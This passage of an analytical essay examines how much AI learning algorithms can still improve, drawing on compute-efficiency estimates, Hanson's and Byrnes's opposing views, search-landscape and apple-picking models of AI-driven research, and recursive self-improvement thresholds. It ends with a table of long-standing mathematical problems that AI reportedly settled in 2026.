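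Josephson's team also tested several changes on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three changes that help at every scale had a combined gain of about 3.5. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, rotary embeddings give the model each word's position, and FlashAttention speeds up the transformer's main calculation. But Josephson estimates that the transformer itself has a gain of 10 to 50 in large models, and that perhaps 99% of all past gains came from changes that need a lot of compute. The 3.5 is not quite comparable with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who point out that FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of arithmetic operations.

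Small experiments can also make bad ideas look good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale" and then disappoint in a large model.

A careful researcher can avoid some of these mistakes by training models of several sizes and comparing how fast they improve. In the invented example above, runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute would reveal that the new method was better. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage in models thousands of times smaller than those of 2023. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. An AI that searches for learning algorithms could use the same technique, but it would still have to tune each candidate well at every size, and it would miss any idea that does nothing below a certain scale, such as step-by-step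 reasoning.

### Small improvements and better data

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a steadier supply of ideas in 2025. He wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds changes that save compute. Many reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and occasionally one by about 10. He guessed that together, including better use of hardware, they were worth about a factor of 4 per year. Eight gains of 1.2 or two gains of 2 would be enough for that, if they multiplied fully.

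Byrnes finds this hard to believe, because a fourfold gain every year for seven years compounds to more than 16,000-fold. He suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then drops to 40% after buying more chips, because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring usage back to 60%, they have done valuable work, and Amodei might count it as a 1.5-fold gain. But the company is only using its chips as well as it did before the purchase, so anyone who also counts the growth in hardware will count the same improvement again. Such gains are also limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

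Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm produced a combined gain of less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, excluding the transformer itself and the correction to model size and data. He counts several other kinds of progress separately, including methods for handling long texts, which he cannot quantify, and training with human feedback, which makes models more useful without reducing the compute needed to train them.

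Byrnes checks his estimate against Karpathy's small chat system. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy spent $73, about 600 times less, to train a system that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible. Byrnes and other outsiders also can't see the unpublished discoveries that Amodei knows about.

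Several researchers think data has contributed more than algorithms. Epoch AI considers Beren Millidge's argument for this view the best one. He points out that developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully processed text, much of it written by other models. A larger model can also teach a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so the technique helps less when there is no better model to learn from.

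Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the progress that came from better training text with the progress that came from better recipes for building a model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text produced a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they produced only about a 15-fold gain, far less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

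This result is consistent with the large role that Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Patel and Han's earliest recipe, GPT-2, already used a transformer, so their comparison starts after the biggest improvement. They also warn that small models benefit most from careful selection of text, and that many changes to model design are valuable because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit their experiments were too small to show.

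A short algorithm can also produce better data. For one recent collection, developers trained a program to predict which web pages would improve a model, and kept those pages. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's comment that automated researchers could make many such improvements by trying different data and measuring the result. Such progress could be fast even if no single idea is large. It is also weak evidence about the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, which would not depend on carefully chosen human text.

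### Hanson's argument that innovation is rarely lumpy

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one decisive idea remains to be found. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones, and that even the larger ones need many small ones to work. He mentions a record of the best locomotive at each time since about 1800, in which jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he rejects the idea that one system could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world "because innovation is rarely that lumpy".

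If progress depends on a few large discoveries rather than many small ones, an early surprise is more likely. Suppose AGI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely to happen at any time, the chance that it arrives within 25 years is about 12%. If it depends on 100 discoveries that take two years each on average, it will probably arrive within about 20 years of the expected date, and the chance that it arrives within 25 years from now is practically zero.

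Hanson proposes using citations to test whether AI advances in larger lumps than other fields do. If it does, the most important AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. But the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in every field, once researchers adjust for how often papers in each field cite one another. In every field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total.

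But that part is not tiny. Citation counts roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. With a typical standard deviation of 1.14 in natural logarithms, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations and the top 10% receive about 44%.

A more serious problem is that citations may not measure the size of an idea. The paper that introduced the transformer is one of the most cited in AI, but it has received only a small fraction of the citations to AI papers, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer provided 72% of the doublings in training efficiency. Scientists may cite the best idea in their field about equally often whether it is twice as good as the next one or a thousand times as good. That would explain why citation patterns look the same in every field even if some fields are much lumpier than others. Hanson thinks this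 explanation is unlikely.

The transformer does fit another part of Hanson's argument. Its designers relied on attention, residual connections and other earlier ideas, and it became so valuable only after engineers worked out how to train very large models.

Future discoveries could be larger than any made so far. Suppose researchers have made 20 major discoveries in AI and will make 10 more, and that the sizes of all 30 come from the same distribution. The largest is equally likely to be any of the 30, so the chance that it is still to come is one in three. This holds however much the sizes vary. If researchers tend to find the largest ideas first, the chance is lower. If a new paradigm differs from everything before it, the sizes of past ideas may not be a good guide at all.

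Hanson's deeper reason is his view that intelligence consists of many tools, most of them fairly specialised. He told AI Impacts that he would reconsider if someone showed that human brains have an important difference in architecture from those of other primates. Byrnes takes the small difference between people and chimpanzees as a sign that one general algorithm produces most of intelligence, so the biological evidence cannot settle their disagreement.

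In the interview, Hanson also expected AGI to be at least a century away. AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than that forecast implied, but a large part of the progress came from training bigger models, which requires no large new idea.

### The compute of a human lifetime

Estimates of how much better learning algorithms could become usually start from the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, in a report for Open Philanthropy, considers it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. A commenter on *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* suggests multiplying such figures by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get the compute of a lifetime of learning, which for Carlsmith's figure is 10^24 FLOP. Another estimate of lifetime compute is 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

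The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10^26 FLOP. A person seems to learn with about 1/300 of that compute if human learning takes an estimated 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/100 if the estimate is 10^24.

These ratios are very uncertain. Carlsmith puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second at less than 10%. But at that rate, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, 10,000 times more than the training run. Language models and people also learn different things. A model picks up dozens of languages and facts from thousands of subjects, while a person learns a few languages and perhaps one profession, along with how to walk, cook and judge other people's moods. And if evolution did part of the brain's training, a fair comparison should include some of evolution's computation.

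Ajeya Cotra raised another objection while working on her forecast of AGI. AlphaStar, an AI that plays *StarCraft II*, used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019. If a lifetime's compute were enough for an AI that could transform the world, somebody might have been able to train one by then, or soon afterwards with a larger budget. Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the brain uses a different kind of learning algorithm, so we can't infer how much compute it needs from how much neural networks need. Cotra's objection is a good one against the view that ordinary neural networks need only a lifetime's compute, but it is weak against Byrnes's view, since nobody could have run an undiscovered algorithm in 2019.

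### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes thinks a new paradigm could need much less than a lifetime's compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that it will produce an AI able to found and run a large company with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, a large model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which a graphics card doing 10^14 operations per second could finish in about ten months. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 40,000 times as much.

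A brain would have to do only about 2.5 × 10^12 useful operations per second for a 32-year lifetime of learning to fit into 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 400 times below Carlsmith's figure, but neuroscientists might one day discover that it is correct, since they don't agree about which of the brain's activity matters. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain's own computation is a good upper bound on what a human-level AI needs, but acknowledges that a public forecast of the requirement on the website Metaculus was far higher.

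This kind of upper bound applies to the best possible software. The first version that works may need much more computing power, as Greenblatt argued in reply to Byrnes. An ordinary chip may also be poorly suited to the brain's algorithm. The lifetime comparison suggests room for better learning algorithms, but Byrnes's figure of 40,000 depends on further guesses about the brain that nobody has been able to check.

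### Estimates of the limits to software

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that software could improve by about 13 factors of ten (ten trillion times) before it reaches a physical limit. The estimate comes from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

One estimate of how much improvement is left starts with a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP, a difference of five factors of ten. The estimate adds another 4 to 12 because a learner could be far better than a human brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution had to build brains from living cells, and people share what they know slowly, through speech and writing. The total is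 9 to 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 13.

More than half of the total comes from the 4 to 12 factors of ten, which rest on judgement. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the later Forethought study, arrived at them by asking various people how far efficiency could rise above the brain's and having others review the answers. In a discussion of the study, one of its authors describes this method and calls such estimates "especially speculative". The gap between the model and a human lifetime is also uncertain. If the comparison starts from a training run of 10^26 FLOP, that gap is two factors of ten, and the total falls to between 6 and 14.

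Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simpler reason to expect plenty of room for improvement. Humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and there is no reason the first should be close to the best possible. People also differ a lot in ability, which suggests that even the human design has not reached its limit.

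But the same work explains why researchers might not be able to use all that room quickly. In the past, growing computing power kept opening up new scales at which nobody had looked for good algorithms, and researchers could find the easy ideas at each one. If computing power stopped growing, they would keep searching at the same scale and soon run out of easy ideas. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer also depended on growing computing power. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all the progress from 2012 to 2023 may have amounted to only a factor of 20.

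### What mathematicians can prove about limits

For some problems, we can calculate a limit on how much improvement is left. One example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Ten names can be in any of 3,628,800 orders, and each comparison has two possible results. Twenty-one comparisons can distinguish at most 2^21, or 2,097,152, orders, so every such method needs at least 22 in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from 1945 that splits the list, sorts the parts and combines them, never needs more than 25. For a million names, every such method needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort needs at most 19 million, so no method that compares pairs can halve merge sort's worst case.

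The proof covers only methods that compare items. If the items are whole numbers, a program can sort them by their digits without comparing them. A proof of this kind can therefore still leave room for improvement if someone changes the problem.

Matrix multiplication has a weaker limit. Multiplying two grids of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers the way schools teach takes 10^12 multiplications. Any method must at least write down the 10^8 numbers in the answer, so the possible improvement is at most about 10,000 times. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method whose number of steps grows as n^2.81, where n is the width of the grid, compared with n^3 for the school method. By 2024 other mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Nobody has proved that it cannot fall to 2, so a much better method may exist. The methods with the lowest exponents are faster only for grids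 too large for any real computer.

Results like these help explain why progress in algorithms is so uneven. Forethought cites a study of many families of algorithms over several decades. For large problems, close to half of the families saw almost no improvement in efficiency, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. Some of those that barely improved may already have been as good as possible, while others may have better methods that nobody has found.

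Proofs of this kind set almost no useful limits on learning, because nobody can state the problem exactly. People agree on what a correctly sorted list is, but not on everything an intelligent learner should be able to do. Learning also works only because the world has patterns. If every possible sequence of data were equally likely, no method could predict the next item better than chance. A useful limit would therefore require an exact description of the patterns in human language, science and business, which nobody has.

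Some limits do apply to learning, but they are too weak to be useful. Any learner needs at least 20 yes-or-no examples to pick the right rule from about a million possibilities. Reading ten trillion tokens takes at least 10^13 operations. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 10^13 times as many, a ratio that matches Forethought's estimate only by coincidence. The reading limit applies only to learners that read all that text, and a better learner might need far less, as children do.

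### Many steps or one

If 13 factors of ten remain, researchers would need about 164 ideas that each gave a 1.2-fold gain, 43 that each gave a twofold gain, or five as large as the transformer was at the scale of 2023. These counts are too low if new ideas overlap as much as past ones did. A single idea that provided the whole improvement would have to be about 30 billion times as large as the transformer. Byrnes's factor of 40,000 is smaller, but still more than 100 times the transformer's gain.

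We can't tell from the brain which of these is closest to the truth. It combines everything that makes a person a good learner in one working design, but that design can have many parts that people may have to discover one at a time. An AI that tests changes that take little compute to test could make steady progress for a long time if 43 twofold improvements remain, but it could run millions of tests without getting any closer if most of the improvement depends on one idea that gives no benefit until it is complete.

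## How the arrangement of ideas decides what a search will find

An AI that can test a million designs will gain a lot from searching some sets of designs and almost nothing from searching others. Economists who study research picture a set of designs as a landscape, in which each design is a place and its performance is the height of the ground. A searcher learns the height only by trying the design. The economist Tom Cunningham argues in his unfinished essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that the value of AI depends on whether the landscape is random, rugged or regular.

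### Three kinds of landscape

In a random landscape, knowing the height at one place doesn't help predict the height anywhere else. Simon's safe with silent dials is an example. Intelligence helps here only by keeping track of which places the searcher has already tried. Cunningham's examples include discovering viruses and breeding plants by keeping the best of each crop. AI can help only by making trials cheaper or faster.

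In a rugged landscape, nearby places have similar heights but distant ones are unrelated, as on a path where each step goes up or down by chance. The best guess for an untested place between two tested ones lies on the straight line between their heights. Beyond the last tested place, the best guess is that place's height. A short formula can make these guesses, so Cunningham thinks intelligence adds little here too. But the economist Steven Callander showed in 2011 that a searcher who always moves to higher ground nearby may stop on a small hill.

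In a regular landscape, a hidden pattern connects distant places, so every earlier trial can improve a guess about a new one. Protein folding is one of Cunningham's examples. AI can help a lot here, because finding the pattern takes intelligence. Newton's laws play a similar role for bridges, since engineers can use them to calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it.

Suppose the designer of a learning algorithm has 20 yes-or-no choices to make, which allows 1,048,576 designs. If performance varies randomly from one design to the next, the designer will test about half of them on average before trying the best one. If each choice raises or lowers performance by a fixed amount regardless of the others, 21 tests are enough: one of a basic design, and one with each choice switched in turn. But the designer has to notice this pattern to know that 21 tests are enough.

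Biologists have a family of models that covers the cases in between, in which the effect of each choice depends on some number of the others. When that number is zero, the landscape has one hill, and changing one choice at a time leads to the top. When every choice affects all the others, the landscape is random. A design is a peak if it beats all 20 designs that differ from it in one choice. Each design has a 1 in 21 chance of being a peak, so there are about 50,000 peaks where a searcher could get stuck.

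Nobody knows which kind of landscape the best learning algorithms are in. Cunningham's notes give improving algorithms as an example of a regular landscape, where a searcher can find patterns that others have missed. OpenAI used smooth trends to predict some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models, which supports this view, at least for changes to existing designs. Byrnes's missing algorithm may be more like a single peak on a flat plain, which someone is more likely to find by studying the cortex than by trial and error.

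### Random draws

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models an economy whose researchers search at random. Each discovery is a draw from a probability distribution of possible techniques, and producers use the best technique found so far. *Innovation as a search process*, a university lecture note on the model, uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw's quality exceeds q is (X/q)^a, where X is the lowest possible quality. A larger exponent a makes excellent techniques rarer.

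On average, N × (X/q)^a of N draws are better than q. This number falls to one when q = X × N^(1/a), so the quality of the best draw grows roughly in proportion to N^(1/a). If a is 2, the best of 100 draws is about ten times as good as the worst possible technique, and each further tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many draws. An AI that multiplied the number of draws by 1,000 would improve the best technique about 32-fold if a is 2, but less than sixfold if a is 4.

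Returns diminish even faster if very good techniques are rarer than in a Pareto distribution. With an exponential distribution, the best draw grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If quality has an upper limit, growth eventually stops.

Random search also makes new records rarer as draws accumulate. The latest of N draws is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has a 1/N chance of setting a record. Doubling the total number of draws therefore produces about 0.7 new records on average, however many draws came before. A field that doubles its total research every ten years will set records at a steady rate, while the work per record keeps growing. This would produce a straight line like the Median Group's.

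The proportional size of the jumps stays the same too. If a is 2, a quarter of new records are at least double the old one, and 1 in 100 is at least ten times as large.

Cunningham points out that if search were purely random, a cave dweller would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer. (Kortum's full model is less extreme, because existing knowledge makes new techniques better.) Real discoveries have prerequisites, and researchers usually have some idea of where to look.

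### Ranking ideas before testing them

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a searcher who uses either a theory or an AI trained on earlier results to estimate each candidate's chance of success, q. Each test costs c, as a fraction of what a success is worth. The best strategy is to test the candidates from the highest q down, stopping at the first success or when q falls below c.

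Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate algorithms work, a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $5 million. A searcher who cannot tell the candidates apart gives each a 2% chance, which is less than the 5% needed to justify a test, and so tests none of them. If an AI instead gives the top four candidates chances of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and all the others less than 5%, the searcher can test those four in order until one works. The probability of finding a working algorithm is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 52%. The search takes 2.8 tests on average, so the expected profit is about $38 million.

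The searcher could save time by running the tests simultaneously, but would lose the chance to stop after an early success. Only three candidates would then be worth testing, because there is only a 2.5% chance that the fourth would succeed and the other three fail. The expected profit would fall to about $35 million. But if each test were a three-month training run, testing four candidates one at a time could take a year. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that good predictions are most valuable when tests are fast, and that AI may bring few gains unless researchers also invest in testing.

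Their model also gives a reason to try strange ideas early. One candidate might have a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion, and another a 50% chance of being worth $200 million. Both are worth $100 million on average, but if their tests cost the same, the searcher should test the long shot first. If it works, there is no need to test the other, and if it fails, the safer candidate is still available. Because competition also matters, a problem few others are working on can be the better choice even if the searcher's predictions about it are poor.

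All this requires a list of candidates and a prediction for each. Agrawal and colleagues had specialised AI in mind, such as programs that rank molecules as possible drugs. An AI that has learned from past successes in machine learning may be good at ranking small changes to the transformer, but rate a completely different learning algorithm as very unlikely to work, or leave it off the list.

### The apple-picking model

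*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, an April 2026 post by Cunningham and Shetty, considers what happens when AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can find some ideas easily and others not at all. Both authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They compare the situation to a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheaper to run but can reach only the lower apples. These are the ideas an agent can find, whatever their depth in the technology tree.

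The model uses λ for the agents' reach, the share of undiscovered ideas that they are able to find at all. People can find every idea. Spending on people is x_H and spending on agents is x_A, while r_H and r_A are the rates at which each unit of spending finds the ideas that remain. The fraction of ideas still undiscovered is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

The λ term counts the ideas that both people and an AI can find, and the 1 − λ term counts those that only people can find.

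Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents can reach only 40% of ideas. For the same yearly spending, people find each remaining idea at a rate of 2% a year, and agents find each one within their reach at 20% a year. After five years, agents working alone would have found 25% of all ideas, and people working alone 10%. After 20 years, agents would have found 39% and people 33%. People would take the lead after about 25 years, and after 50 they would have found 63%, while agents would still be at 40%.

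Cunningham and Shetty suggest measuring an agent's ability by the point at which a person with the same budget catches up. Early in their post, they write that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of professional work. Later they put the figure at around a month, based on "a very loose reading of the evidence".

With either figure, running an agent twice does not double the result, because the first run finds most of the ideas the agent can find. In the illustration, agents find 35% of all ideas in their first ten years and 5% in the next ten, while people find 18% and then 15%. For the same reason, an agent will improve an algorithm more if only people have worked on it than if other agents have already improved it.

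A company that wants the most ideas for its money should start with agents if λ × r_A is greater than r_H. It should switch to people when its spending on agents reaches

(1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)].

At that point, spending another dollar on people yields as many ideas as spending it on agents. In the illustration, the expression in square brackets equals 6, and the switch comes after about nine years' worth of spending on agents. By then the agents have found five sixths of the ideas they can reach, or a third of all ideas. All later spending should go to people. People use up the ideas agents can reach and the ideas they can't at the same rate, so switching back to the same agents never becomes worthwhile.

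After the switch, people still find 2% of the remaining ideas a year, so the agents have moved the field forward once without changing its later rate of progress. The model therefore predicts one jump for each generation of AI, which the mathematician Terence Tao also expects in his field. If a new generation raised reach from 40% to 60% immediately after the switch, it would find another 22% of all ideas before people became the better investment again. Cunningham and Shetty expect actual progress to look smoother, because companies release models often and people's discoveries create new work for agents.

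They also expect agents' reach to vary across AI research. Agents can improve prompts, or the software around a finished model, by quick trial and error. Agents may do much less for pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge amount of text, because tests in large models are slow and expensive. Byrnes's missing algorithm would replace pretraining as language models use it, so the largest discovery may be in the area where agents can help least.

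### Who finds an idea first

Suppose people and agents search at the same time, still at yearly rates of 2% for people and 20% for agents. The chance that agents are first to an idea both can find is their share of the combined rate, 0.20/0.22, or about 91%. Agents can reach only 40% of ideas, so they are first to about 36% of all ideas. People are first to the other 64%, if they keep looking for long enough.

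| Agents' reach | Ideas that agents find first | The same, if agents search ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 40% |
| 60% | 55% | 59% |
| 80% | 73% | 79% |
| 100% | 91% | 99% |

Searching faster makes little difference, because agents already find most of the ideas within their reach before people do. Extending their reach helps much more, even if it happens late. If reach rises from 40% to 70% after five years, people will have found about 10% of the newly reachable ideas by then. Agents will find most of the rest first, which will bring their share of all ideas to 61%. If the same increase comes after 20 years, their share will still be 55%.

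Early results would make agents look better than they are. In the illustration, with reach fixed at 40%, agents make 80% of all discoveries at the start. Their share falls to 45% after ten years and 11% after 20, because few reachable ideas remain.

Continued failure to find a particular idea is also evidence that it is out of reach. If Byrnes's algorithm had a 40% chance of being within reach at the start and was still missing after ten years of searching at these rates, that chance would have fallen to 8%. The real figures could be very different. Researchers would need a list of undiscovered ideas to measure an AI's reach directly.

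### When discoveries extend the agents' reach

In AI research, a discovery can improve the next generation of agents. Cunningham and Shetty add this to their model by setting the next generation's reach to β × (ideas found so far − a minimum). Here β is the reach each further idea adds, and the minimum is the number of ideas people need before they can build a useful agent. In each generation, agents find everything within their reach and people find a fixed fraction of the rest.

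Further progress depends on how densely ideas are packed just above the agents' current reach. If the density there is f, a small increase d in reach gives agents another f × d ideas. Each idea raises the next generation's reach by β, so together they raise it by β × f × d. If β × f is greater than 1, each increase is larger than the one before, and progress continues without further help from people.

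For example, suppose reach starts at 40% and the next generation adds 4 percentage points. If β × f is 0.8, later increases shrink to 3.2 points, 2.6 points and so on, and reach never gets past 60%. If β × f is 1.25, they grow to 5 points, 6.3 points and so on, and agents can find everything after seven generations.

A tree with many ideas just out of reach can therefore lead to runaway progress, while one with the same number spread thinly may lead only to a short burst. Earlier work by people makes the condition harder to meet. If they have already found half the ideas just above the agents' reach, only the other half are new, so β × f would have to be greater than 2.

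The density may also change along the way, so agents could improve rapidly for several generations and then reach a gap. Byrnes's theory resembles a tree with one enormous apple near the top and little else around it. The model cannot represent this well because it counts all ideas equally. Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improving version a proof of concept and do not estimate β or f.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, which it calls a reproduction number. This number is based on the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. If it is above 1, improvements compound across generations. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is still below 1, for instance if researchers were already very productive.

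### Faster researchers and extra researchers

Many economists instead treat AI as a tool that makes human researchers faster, usually by automating part of their work. Others treat it as a supply of extra researchers who can do anything people can, as long as there is enough computing power to run them. In both kinds of model, better AI raises the rate of progress and the rate stays higher. The table applies these assumptions to the earlier rates of 2% and 20% and shows the share of all ideas that somebody has found.

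| Years | People alone | People working twice as fast | People and agents with 40% reach | People and agents with full reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 32% | 67% |
| 10 | 18% | 33% | 46% | 89% |
| 20 | 33% | 55% | 59% | 99% |
| 50 | 63% | 86% | 78% | almost 100% |

For the first 20 years, agents with limited reach add more ideas than doubling the speed of human researchers would, but after 50 years they have added fewer. With these agents, researchers would have 78% of the ideas after 50 years. A forecaster who saw only the first five years might conclude that AI had made researchers almost four times as fast, and so predict 98%.

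Most of the older models describe the state of knowledge with a single number, such as the efficiency of the best algorithm. Cunningham and Shetty use two: how many ideas are left within the agents' reach and how many are left beyond it. For example, two trees may have the same number of apples left, but a robot can't pick any from a tree whose remaining apples are all at the top, beyond its reach.

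In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) focus mostly on how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further gains. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to improve the algorithms. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by more than 1% in total, progress accelerates without more people or computing power. They estimate that this would happen if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%, although it has been rising.

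Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI could cause a temporary "growth spurt" by improving only some of the algorithms that training requires. If two necessary processes each take 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, which is still just over half. A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit, such as full use of a chip's capacity. In a summary of the work, METR (2026) lists several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but finds none of them strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

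### Where the assumptions may fail

The number of correct steps in a row that a search can manage is unlikely to have a sharp limit. In Byrnes's example of a problem that takes 20 such steps, an agent that gets each step right half the time will need about a million attempts. A company could pay for those if each were cheap enough, but multiplying the budget by 1,000 adds only ten steps. A better model that gets each step right 80% of the time would need only about 87 attempts at the 20-step problem.

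This is consistent with Cunningham's observation in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. In a note for METR (2026), he also draws agents' returns to spending as flattening sooner than people's, which he thinks is accurate for most current tasks but could change. METR (2026) has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents.

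The model also assumes that each find is independent of the others, which is doubtful for copies of one AI. Some reachable ideas will be much harder to find than others. If agents find half of the reachable ideas at a rate of 38% a year and the other half at 2%, the average rate is still 20%, but agents are first to only 29% of all ideas instead of 36%.

People can choose where to look. If they left the reachable 40% to agents and divided all their effort among the other ideas, they would find 3.3% of those each year instead of 2%. Cunningham and Shetty admit that real researchers direct their attention this way, and are not sure how much it would change their own results.

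Their model leaves out the cost of experiments, which may be its least realistic assumption for learning algorithms. Suppose a person needs $1,000 of time to come up with a candidate and an agent needs $10. If a test costs $10, the agent is about 50 times cheaper with the test included. If a test costs $10,000, the totals are $11,000 for the person and $10,010 for the agent, so the agent saves only 9%. An agent with 40% reach would then find fewer ideas per dollar than a person from the beginning, so a company should not start with agents.

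An AI could still save money by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of an economic model and got conflicting answers. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, says the answer depends on whether the landscape has a simple hidden pattern. If it does, thinking harder helps, and if it doesn't, nothing can replace more data. He adds that many fields that once looked hopelessly complicated turned out to have such a pattern.

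The shape of the landscape may help explain why AI has sped up some kinds of discovery more than others. In August 2026, METR's *Q* (2026) reported a sharp acceleration in finding security flaws, a smaller one in mathematics and no clear one in optimising algorithms. But companies have also spent heavily on finding security flaws, and AI developers may be keeping better algorithms secret. METR had not yet tested the apple-picking model against these figures.

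Finally, the tree in Cunningham and Shetty's model grows no new apples, whereas in a technology tree each discovery can make others possible. If each idea that agents find brings an average of half a new idea within their reach, the total number they can find doubles. If it brings an average of one or more, they never run out, even if their abilities never improve.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that when new ideas are combinations of old ones, they can multiply until researchers no longer have the capacity to test them. Charles Jones, another economist, considers recipes that either include or leave out each of N ingredients, which gives 2^N recipes. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so even if their quality follows an exponential distribution, each addition improves the best recipe by the same amount. Agrawal and colleagues object that this assumes somebody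 tests every recipe. Fifty ingredients allow about 10^15 recipes, so a searcher who can run a million tests will try one in a billion of them. The more ingredients there are, the more the result depends on how well the searcher chooses which recipes to test.

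## Long-sought results that AI has found

In 2026, AI systems settled many problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for decades. These cases help test whether people had missed important ideas within their reach, because we know how old each problem is and something about how hard people tried to solve it.

| Problem | First asked | What AI found in 2026 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
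| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | a proof | 167 years |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | a counterexample | 87 years |
| Sunflower conjecture | 1960 | a proof | 66 years |
| VP versus VNP | 1979 | a proof that they differ | 47 years |
| Strongly polynomial linear programming | about 1980 | an algorithm | about 46 years |
| Exponential time hypothesis | 1999 | an algorithm that refutes it | 27 years |
| Unique games conjecture | 2002 | a proof | 24 years |

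A problem can stay unsolved for a long time because its solution is deep or only because the solution takes a lot of searching to find, and we can't tell which from how fast AI solves it. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents reached a proposed solution to a famous problem in 88 hours, but agents could make several discoveries in sequence in that time. A short version that uses only old mathematics, if people later manage to write one, would be better evidence that the solution was hard to find rather than deep.

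### A counterexample that is easy to check

Polynomials can define a rule for moving points. For example, the rule (x, y) → (x + y², y) slides each point sideways by the square of its height. It leaves areas unchanged, and the rule (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes it. The factor by which a rule scales small areas near a point is its Jacobian determinant, which a student can calculate from the polynomials' derivatives.

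In 1939 the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked about rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. If the rule's stretching factor (its Jacobian determinant) is the same nonzero number everywhere, can other polynomials always undo the rule? In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. It also settles every higher dimension, because the extra variables can stay as they are, but it does not settle the question in two dimensions.

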